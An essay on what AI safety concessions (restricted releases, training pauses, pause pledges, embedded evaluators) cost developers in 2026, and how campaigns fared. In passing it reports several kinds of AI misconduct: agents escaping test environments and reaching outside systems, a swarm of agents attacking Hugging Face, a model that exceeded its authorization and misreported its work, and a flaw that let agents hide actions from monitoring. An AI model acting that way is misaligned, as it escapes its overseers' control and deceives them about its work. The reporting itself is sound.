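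### A release with abilities withheld

OpenAI began to release Astra on 3 September, but reserved its strongest hacking abilities for a small group. According to Fortune, the group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it would admit more users once it was confident it had found "the right calibration" between helping defenders and preventing misuse. Google also restricted access to its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, when it announced the model on 30 September. About four weeks later, thezvi described Argon as still in its evaluation period.

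A restriction like this blocks some sales and may lose the developer others if the affected customers move other work to a rival. Suppose a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year would earn 3% of it from advanced security work, half of that from customers it approves. Refusing the other customers costs it $750 million a year. If those customers also spend $5 billion a year with the developer on other tasks, and a fifth of that spending moves to a rival, the developer loses another $1 billion. The total loss is 3.5% of revenue, most of it from work the developer was willing to do.

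Such a restriction leaves few chips idle while customers are waiting for computing power, because the chips that would have handled forbidden requests can handle permitted ones. The developer has already paid to train the model, but the same training also made it better at ordinary programming, which everyone can still buy.

A restricted release may save the company money if the alternative is delaying the whole release. If OpenAI had held back all of Astra until it was ready to offer the hacking features to everyone, it would have lost the ordinary sales too. For a campaigner who wants to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation, restricted access should therefore be a much cheaper concession for the developer than a later release. However, the restriction has to work, and the developer has to keep paying for the checks on who gets access.

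Even a small condition on using a model may drive customers towards a rival. When Anthropic introduced version 5 of its Mythos and Fable models in June 2026, it said it would keep customers' requests and the models' answers for 30 days to look for misuse. Business customers disliked this, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Anthropic later listed the rule among the risks to its business, particularly if competitors promised to keep no data. In August, OpenAI announced an option to do that.

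Less than a month later, Anthropic said it was developing an alternative, and it began offering an early version in November. Customers still have to keep the data for 30 days, but on their own servers. Anthropic's automated systems run occasional 15-minute checks for signs of a cyberattack and alert both the customer and Anthropic, whose staff cannot read the data. The alternative burdens customers less and keeps part of the safeguard, but Anthropic can no longer investigate an alert itself.

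Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule cost the company more once OpenAI gave customers a way to avoid it. If every developer had kept data for 30 days, a bank that disliked the rule would have had to accept it or do without the best models. The formal models describe this difference between the cost of acting alone and the cost when the whole industry acts together. No published figure shows how much business Anthropic lost, but thezvi lists the retention rule among several things that hurt the company's third quarter.

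Restricting a model before release is also cheaper than withdrawing it afterwards. Barnes reports that Anthropic warns investors it might have to withdraw or retrain models at significant expense. At an annual revenue run rate of $81 billion, withdrawing a model that brings in 40% of revenue would put $2.7 billion of Anthropic's monthly sales at risk. Some customers would switch to an older Claude model, but others have built products that work only with the newest one.

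### A halt to training

Stopping training doesn't immediately affect sales, because customers keep using existing models. The developer loses sales later if the next model is late. Until then, it mostly pays for chips and for researchers who have to find other work.

A developer that stopped all its research computing would pay a lot for idle chips. Anthropic spent $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, or about $33 million a day. Two weeks at that rate is roughly $460 million, or 2.8% of its revenue for the half-year. Stopping would save little of this because Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft "regardless of actual usage", according to thezvi.

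These commitments are also growing. Under a separate agreement, Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Two weeks of that contract will cost about $1.4 billion, three times what Anthropic spent on all its research computing in two weeks earlier in the year.

However, when chips are not training a model, developers can use them for other work, as they did during the pauses of 2026. Those pauses followed incidents over the summer and autumn in which AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of closed environments and reached outside computer systems.

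| Episode in 2026 | Reason given | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training of its latest models, August | A security incident in July and signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking | Two weeks, with the largest training run on hold until 28 August | Smaller training runs, tests, other research and customer products |
| OpenAI releases Astra late and with restrictions, from 3 September | The same | A number of weeks late; restrictions open-ended | Sales of Astra without its strongest hacking abilities |
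| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments, reported on 31 August | Security incidents during tests | Several weeks | Training in other environments |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, September | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | 11 days, until 1 October | Attempts by OpenAI's own agents to break its defences |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, late September | The model was not good enough at staying within its instructions and reporting its work | Never released; its successor came out on 17 November | Work on the successor |

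Meta is another example, but a much less clear one. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He was also implying that the industry did not need to slow down together, so he had a reason to show that companies could act on their own.

OpenAI's August pause was only partial. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest in its policy on dangerous abilities. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave that finding and the July incident as the company's two reasons for strengthening its safeguards.

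OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, only for its latest models intended for customers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI later explained that it used the two weeks to seal off its training systems and extend its monitoring, then continued with smaller runs under stricter controls. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) says that the company also moved resources towards safety.

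OpenAI also used its computing during the broader September pause, when it set teams of its own AI agents to try to escape from the restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mistakes in the company's own systems, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI made the repairs, cut the training systems off from the internet, and restarted training on 1 October. It described the exercise three weeks later in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

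Outsiders cannot easily judge whether 11 days was long enough. In a review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs when *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported on their work. A pause costs a company less if it can resume without waiting for an outsider to agree.

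The two pauses lasted 25 days in total. If they delayed OpenAI's next model by the same amount, and that model would have raised sales by 10%, the company lost about $340 million. Twenty-five days is also about half the median competitive lead. The actual delay may well have been shorter, because smaller-scale work continued during the first pause and some of the repairs would have been necessary anyway.

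### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but said the model wasn't as good as OpenAI wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November instead, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for an upgrade, depending on when in October the original would have come out.

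The wait cost OpenAI between about $230 million and $650 million, or at most 1.3% of a year's revenue, again assuming that an upgrade raises sales by 10%. The wait would have cost less if customers were content with the existing Astra. OpenAI also had to write off some of the work on the shelved version, although much of it presumably went into the next one.

There is little sign that the delay did lasting damage to OpenAI's position. The company said that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of multistep professional work, at a fraction of the cost. That is one test, chosen by the company selling the model, but the claim would be surprising if two pauses and a cancelled release had left it unable to compete.

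The delay may not have improved safety much either. OpenAI says in its safety report that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes these findings and adds that similar scores may mean OpenAI is losing ground, because a more capable model needs better safeguards. The comparison is with the older Astra, so the new model could still be a large improvement on the one OpenAI shelved. But campaigners who win a delay should probably ask what the developer will do with the time.

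### The price of promising to pause

The developers chose these pauses after something had gone wrong, and could end them when they liked. A company that accepts a pause condition, by contrast, commits itself before it knows whether it will have to stop or for how long. The condition's expected cost is the chance that it applies multiplied by the cost of the pause.

The cost of that pause depends heavily on its length. Let g be the amount by which the run rate grows each month, d the length of the pause in months, and T the number of months over which the company counts its losses. If the pause starts immediately, stops growth while it lasts, and growth then resumes at its old pace, the lost revenue is

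g × d × (T − d/2) / 12

Dividing by 12 converts a yearly rate into monthly revenue. The next table applies this to Anthropic over two years, starting from its run rate of $81 billion and adding $5.3 billion a month. That would produce about $188 billion of revenue in 2028, close to the company target of $190 billion to $200 billion reported by PYMNTS.

| Length of pause | Revenue lost over two years | Share of two years' revenue ($290 billion) | Expected cost if there is a 10% chance of such a pause |
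|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | $5 billion | 2% | $0.5 billion |
| One month | $10 billion | 4% | $1 billion |
| Three months | $30 billion | 10% | $3 billion |
| Six months | $56 billion | 19% | $5.6 billion |
| One year | $96 billion | 33% | $9.6 billion |

Rare long pauses can account for most of the expected cost of a promise to pause. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company will have to pause, and that four out of five pauses last a month while the fifth lasts a year. The expected cost is $2.8 billion, and 70% of it comes from the year-long pause, which has only a 2% chance of happening. Two executives who disagree only about that chance can therefore reach very different estimates of what the promise will cost.

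Nobody knows the maximum length of a pause under a condition such as "stop until the safeguards are adequate". If the missing safeguard is a stronger lock on a server, the work might take two weeks. If it is a reliable way to check whether a very capable model is hiding something, researchers may need years or may never succeed. A company that pauses alone for that long would also lose existing customers, a loss the table leaves out.

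Campaigners could make a pause condition cheaper by limiting it, for example by asking a developer to stop for up to 60 days after a serious incident and to let outside evaluators inspect the repairs before it restarts. By the formula, a 60-day pause that stopped growth completely would cost Anthropic about $20 billion over two years, but the company would at least know the worst case. The weakness is that the developer could resume on day 61 with the problem unsolved.

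The cost would be smaller if all developers stopped together, because customers would have no better model to move to and the idle chips could serve them instead. But a long industry-wide pause would still be expensive because developers have signed agreements for future computing. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of its commitments to fall due by the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year.

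If its revenue run rate stayed at $81 billion, Anthropic could roughly cover the $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 and about $11 billion of other costs, based on its spending in early 2026. In later years it would fall short, unless it found more customers for its existing models or persuaded its suppliers to renegotiate. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, according to NDTV Profit, that slower growth than expected could strain its finances and raise the risk of default. Each new computing contract therefore makes a future pause more costly, even if every rival pauses too.

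### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous abilities in its models. The policy included an open-ended commitment to pause development if the models advanced faster than the company's ability to keep them safe, as Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, removed that commitment and introduced "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", which contain goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself against.

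Competition was the main reason Anthropic eased its restrictions. Semafor reported at the time that the company wanted to avoid slowing development, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. thezvi finds the same position in the company's prospectus. Anthropic will put outside evaluators in its offices whatever its rivals do, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. Anthropic also claims there that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI, which is the kind of work a pause would stop.

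Breaking the pledge had become far more valuable to Anthropic. A month's revenue was about $3.4 million in 2023 and $6.75 billion at the October 2026 run rate, roughly 2,000 times as much. In 2023 the company's models were also far from the abilities that worried its staff most, so it could expect not to have to pause for some time. By early 2026 they were much closer, and Anthropic began its company-wide security effort only two months after the change.

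Ahold Delhaize likewise moved its cage-free deadline as the expense approached. Tech Trenches concludes, more harshly, that Anthropic kept only the promises it could afford, and the history of the pause pledge supports this.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that a lone pause might cost a great deal and still not make anyone safer, because less careful developers would carry on. This argument is about the benefit of pausing, and a company could accept it even if pausing cost nothing. The evidence from 2026 doesn't separate the two explanations well. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer without waiting for its rivals, but the pause was short and aimed at faults in its own systems that no rival could fix.

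The new condition may rarely be met. A company that will pause only when it has a significant lead needs to be far enough ahead to stop, finish the safety work and restart before a rival catches up. By Epoch AI's figures, half of all leaders lost their position within about seven weeks. That would have been enough time for OpenAI's two pauses, but not for a year's work on an unsolved safety problem.

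## What campaigners have asked of AI developers and what they got

Campaigners have been asking AI developers to pause since 2023. Developers paused several times in 2026, but they attributed each pause to a security incident or their own tests, never to a campaign. Demands that would cost developers less have made more progress, although developers themselves proposed the most successful one.

### Letters, marches and hunger strikes

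In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most advanced systems for at least six months. No major developer stopped. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports interviews with experts who signed the letter early on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks a pause made little sense then, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had. Anthropic, which he runs, had little revenue in 2023, so a pause would have cost it little money, though it might have fallen behind its competitors.

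In a later statement, the institute went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Only governments could impose such a ban. More than 50,000 people had signed the statement when AI Safety Newsletter reported on it.

Other campaigners went to the companies' offices. In 2025 a handful of activists in California, Britain and India went on hunger strike against the development of superintelligent AI, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* One of them, Michael Trazzi, spent a week outside Google DeepMind in London. After attending a short protest by the campaign group PauseAI, he had decided that only people who came every day and were "actually being annoying" would put pressure on a company. Google DeepMind continued developing AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI also continued after nearly 200 people marched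 past their offices in March 2026 to ask for a pause that all of them would join.

None of this threatened the companies with much of a loss. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has said its protests are often very small because people who understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". The Rainforest Action Network, by contrast, could hold up to 100 demonstrations in a day. A consumer boycott would also put limited pressure on Anthropic, which gets about a fifth of its revenue from two customers.

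Some people in the industry have fought back. A network of political funds with more than $100 million, whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supports candidates who favour AI and opposes those who don't. In 2025 OpenAI also sent subpoenas, legal orders to hand over documents, to more non-profits than people had first realised, according to Transformer's *A deal not worth making*. One went to The Midas Project, a watchdog that Tyler Johnston founded to press AI companies to publish safety commitments and keep them. Publishing a policy costs little, but in Baron and Diermeier's model a company may fight even a cheap demand to discourage the next one. OpenAI may have wanted the documents for its lawsuit with Elon Musk, which was under way at the time.

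### The staff letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that chief executives and chief scientists were among them. The number of signatories soon passed 1,200.

The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter asked the American government, rather than their employers, to support international work on technology and rules for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi reads the letter as a request to prepare for slowing down later. Until a government uses these controls,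 they cost a developer almost nothing.

Unlike marchers, staff can put pressure on a company by leaving for a rival. But when chief executives sign a letter alongside staff, it looks less like a campaign against the companies and more like an industry asking for rules that bind everyone, as American egg producers did in 2011. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same reasoning: many leading developers think a slowdown may be necessary, but none can risk starting one alone.

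The letter's signers have received little so far. In September, President Trump rejected a slowdown, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. His government set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents that month, which might be a small first step, but there is no evidence that the letter led to it.

### The pledge to admit evaluators

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier developer with much the same access as employees. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes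 the access as permanent.

Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day that evaluators with employee-like access were "a great idea" and that OpenAI would "do the same". Musk also agreed with Amodei but thought research itself was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

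Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) criticizes Anthropic for committing on its own only to outside monitoring, while any slowdown depends on its competitors and on governments. Companies would need an antitrust exemption from the US government before they could discuss slowing down.

Letting outsiders observe its work costs an AI developer little money. Six employees of METR, the non-profit that had already studied Anthropic's research, now have desks and computers at Anthropic. If each of them took up all the time of two Anthropic employees, the cost would be $12 million, at the $1 million per employee for six months used for the other running costs. That is 0.07% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, about the same share of sales that cage-free eggs cost food companies.

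According to a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, carried in The Indian Express as *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight*, both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control in early October over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take what they learned to a rival. One proposal was to have company employees observe the evaluators. Anthropic disputes that this describes all its discussions. By early October, more than 200 researchers had signed an open letter asking for independent evaluation, broad access to models, and protection for evaluators against retaliation by the companies, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*.

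Anthropic published the terms of outside evaluator METR's access on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR's staff can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, but cannot see customers' data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can black out narrowly defined details, and METR may publicly object when it does. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish, although Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access later.

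OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce will examine OpenAI's own safety tests for six weeks. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but says their access is nothing like an employee's. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages, they can talk only to certain people, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also think that Altman's pledge has been weakened. They have a grievance against the company, but the short contracts and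 narrow tasks support their view.

Both companies conceded desks, computers and technical access before they conceded publication, and OpenAI has so far given access only for short periods. They conceded most on the parts of the demand that cost them least. Sainsbury's similarly gave its chickens more space but kept the fast-growing breeds. Comparing parts of a single demand may give better evidence that cost matters than comparing separate campaigns, because the companies, the demand and the public pressure were the same throughout.

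### Whether campaigners caused it

Amodei says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He does not cite a campaign as a reason. He does link to the staff letter and borrow its title, so it may have influenced how he put his case. But The Decoder reports that in June, before the staff published anything, he had already called for compulsory testing by outsiders and for a government agency able to block dangerous models.

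Anthropic faced other pressures that September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the company, resigned in the week of the essay, warning that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and Alberto mentions the suspicion that the essay was marketing, though he prefers to take Amodei at his word. In October the company was still working out what its evaluators could see and publish, which suggests that it made the pledge in some haste. Either the resignation or several months of alarming incidents could explain that haste.

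Altman's pledge has a simpler explanation, since his main competitor had just made the same one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how he encourages competitors to match Anthropic's safety practices. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then "become much more interested" in the practice. He has an interest in believing this, but it is plausible because AI companies compete so hard for researchers.

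By November OpenAI had other reasons to act. California sued the company in the same week that OpenAI announced its evaluators, and the state's attorney general spoke of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI said its agreements with the evaluators supported its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary safety agreement that it and five other companies had signed in September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

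Outside campaigners may still have helped in ways that are hard to see. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, gives the example of Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. The public disliked them and they concluded that they had failed, but more moderate groups then won changes in home insulation policy. Demands for a total stop could similarly have made a request for evaluators look modest, though no one has shown that this happened at Anthropic or OpenAI. On the present evidence, the incidents were probably the main cause of Anthropic's pledge, the staff contributed something, and Anthropic's example explains most of OpenAI's pledge.

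### Cheap and costly demands

The table puts the demands in rough order of what they would cost a developer.

| Demand | Target | Pressure | Likely cost to a developer | Response by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for slowing AI development (2026) | US government | Letter from more than 1,200 staff | Almost nothing until someone uses the tools | Hotline with China, but no slowdown |
| Independent evaluation (2026) | Anthropic, OpenAI | Letter from more than 200 researchers, after the companies' own pledges | About 0.07% of revenue for six evaluators, plus the risk to secrets | Mostly granted to METR by Anthropic; short, narrow projects at OpenAI |
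| A pause if every major developer joins (2026) | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | March of nearly 200 people | Almost nothing to promise, billions of dollars if it happens | No joint pause |
| A pause of at least six months (2023) | All AI laboratories | Open letter | Up to 19% of two years' revenue at Anthropic's present size | No pause |
| An end to work on superintelligence (2025) | Google DeepMind and other developers | Hunger strikes by a handful of people | Much of the revenue that investors expect | Work continued |
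| A ban on superintelligence (2025) | Governments | More than 50,000 signatures | The same | No ban |

The first three demands are cheap to accept and the last three are expensive. On a generous count, campaigners partly won two of the six, evaluation and the tools for slowing down, and both were cheap. With only six cases, this is weak evidence that cost decides which demands companies accept. If two wins fell at random among the six demands, both would be cheap ones in 3 of the 15 possible combinations, or 20% of the time. Excluding the hotline, which may have had nothing to do with the letter, leaves one win, which had a 50% chance of being a cheap demand.

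Even that win is doubtful, because the companies made their pledges before the earliest record of the researchers' letter. The cheap demands also differ from the expensive ones in when they were made and who made them. They all date from 2026, when AI systems had begun to cause real damage, and two of them came from people whom developers want to employ or work with. The expensive ones came earlier and mostly from outsiders. The marchers asked for a promise that would have cost almost nothing, and they didn't get it. Anthropic says it would slow down if the whole industry did, which is close to what they asked for, but Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

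AI developers have also sometimes acted when the cost was high, and each of the following steps almost certainly cost more than giving desks to six evaluators. In 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and restricted parts of it after officials raised concerns about what it could do, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI then stopped some of its most important training for 25 days in total after its agents got out of their test environments.

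In those cases, refusing would also have hurt the developers. A company that ignores export controls breaks the law, and one that keeps training agents it cannot contain may cause the next attack. Hiatt and colleagues found something similar in the oil industry, where companies changed their practices under the threat of a law but mostly responded to protests with symbolic gestures. Protesters have not yet created a threat on that scale for AI developers, so the record doesn't show how developers would respond to one.

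Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, is encouraged by the campaign against slavery in Britain. Abolition was "extremely costly", he says, "and yet they did it anyway". The abolitionists won by changing the law, which took two decades for the slave trade and about three more for slavery itself. Campaigners who expect superintelligence within a few years think they have less time than that.

### Karnofsky's case for asking for cheap things

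Holden Karnofsky thinks campaigners should deliberately look for demands that are cheap for companies to meet. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, which funded many of the cage-free campaigns, and now works at Anthropic. He is married to Anthropic's president and has a large financial stake in the company. He discloses his job and marriage in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2025, and says he isn't a neutral party.

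He accepts that only government rules could make the risk from AI really low, because they would bind every company at once. But when Open Philanthropy took up farm animal welfare, activists were handing out leaflets about veganism, protesting with fake blood and hoping for bans, and they achieved much more once they asked companies for cage-free pledges. He says that each legal victory would have done more good, but that activists have to fight over every line of a law, whereas a company might give in when ten protesters appeared. He says, "This only works because there are measures that are cheap". He believes that AI developers could take many such measures without losing the race, and that campaigners waste an opportunity if they hold out for a complete solution.

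He doesn't expect the egg campaigns' tactics to work in exactly the same way on AI companies, which are bigger than most food companies and probably more willing to ignore a protest. He would rely more on journalists who compare the companies' safety records, because employees and recruits read the comparisons. He thinks most of the work is deciding what to ask for. A promising safety measure can turn out to have many faults and to burden the company more than expected, and somebody has to fix these problems before other companies will adopt it. People inside a developer can do this more easily than people outside, which is one of his reasons for working at one.

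Anthropic obviously benefits if campaigners ask it only for measures that cost it little. That is a reason to check his argument rather than reject it, and the pledges on evaluators a year later fit it reasonably well. But his account of the egg campaigns is too simple. Ten protesters could frighten a food company in 2016 because years of investigations and new laws had come first, and AI campaigners have had much less time to prepare.

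Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky, pointed out that xAI's model Grok had recently identified itself as Hitler and made antisemitic remarks. Journalists covered this widely, but the company was still operating and apparently still hiring. Karnofsky answered that xAI did at least have a written safety policy, and that some food companies also behave much better than others. He would not like a world in which leading developers take good precautions and the others take poor ones, but he thinks it would be much safer than one in which nobody had tried.

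### One company that refuses

In *I’m skeptical that corporate AI safety commitments work like @Holden Karnofsky suggests*, Ulrik Horn says he thinks the comparison with eggs fails at this point. If one food company goes cage-free for a few months, some hens have better lives whatever its rivals do. With AI, campaigners may have to persuade every developer and keep them all persuaded, because one company that drops its precautions for a few months could cause the harm the others avoided.

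He also suggests a reply. If companies with 60% of the industry took precautions during a critical period, the risk might still fall considerably. Which of the two is right depends on how dangerous each remaining company is. Suppose there are five developers, that those who take precautions cause no harm, and that each of the others causes a disaster with probability p, independently of the rest. With n companies refusing, the chance of at least one disaster is

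1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance that each company without precautions causes a disaster | All five refuse | Two refuse (60% coverage) | One refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.6% | 4.0% | 2% |
| 50% | 97% | 75% | 50% |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

In the top row, persuading three of the five companies removes about 59% of the risk, so each pledge is worth having, much as with cage-free pledges. In the bottom row, persuading three removes only about 1%, and Horn is right that almost all of the reduction depends on the last company.

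How much a measure achieves when only one company adopts it also depends on the kind of measure. Stronger safeguards on a company's test environment prevent accidents there even if a rival has none. A filter that stops people from using a model to design a weapon achieves much less if they can get the same help elsewhere. The benefit of delaying a release is probably the easiest to lose, because another developer has typically taken the lead within about seven weeks, so others may soon have whatever one company holds back.

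Karnofsky makes another argument for partial coverage, which the formula leaves out. Careful companies could use their own AI systems to detect and stop dangerous ones built by others, and the side with most of the resources usually wins, so a pledge would also reduce the risk from companies that refuse to make it. But this argument holds only if the careful companies stay among the leaders, so it is stronger for measures that don't slow them down. It also gives an employee of a leading developer a convenient reason to keep racing.

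Horn's objection, if correct, would make the whole effort harder for campaigners. They tend to begin with the companies most likely to agree, so if the last company matters most, they have to win over the one that cares least. Karnofsky himself said in 2025 that many developers do not want to slow down at all and would be delighted if Anthropic did, rejecting the common view that everyone wants to slow down and is only waiting for the rest. The staff letter and the replies to Amodei suggest that more people in the industry now hold that view, or at least say they do.

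### Steps or substitutes

A small concession can lead to a larger one, as some food companies' small first orders of cage-free eggs did. Accepting evaluators could be an especially useful first step towards slowing down, because a developer that agrees to slow down if its rivals do needs to know whether they have. Amodei calls evaluators the key to verifying any such agreement. In his November essay he asked for more than he had in September, proposing a law that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators, limit how fast AI may improve itself, and control the pace of development. He said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily.

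Outside evaluation may also take the place of a more expensive concession, such as a pause. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause in February 2026 and offered to bring in outside evaluators in September. According to CNA, AI companies present outside evaluation as a way to develop the technology safely "without slowing its development", though Amodei's essay does not present it that way. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US warns campaigners against treating some developers as the good ones, because he thinks they are all in the same race. A developer with METR in its offices can tell politicians and recruits that someone is watching, and they may then see less need for a law.

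By December, thezvi thought the commitment to evaluators had "not entirely survived contact with reality" because the companies had intellectual property to protect (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow their six weeks with about eight more in early 2027, with access to more models. METR and OpenAI have agreed in principle on a broader study of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope. If both go ahead on wider terms, OpenAI will have moved closer to what Altman promised, though neither would require it to train models more slowly.
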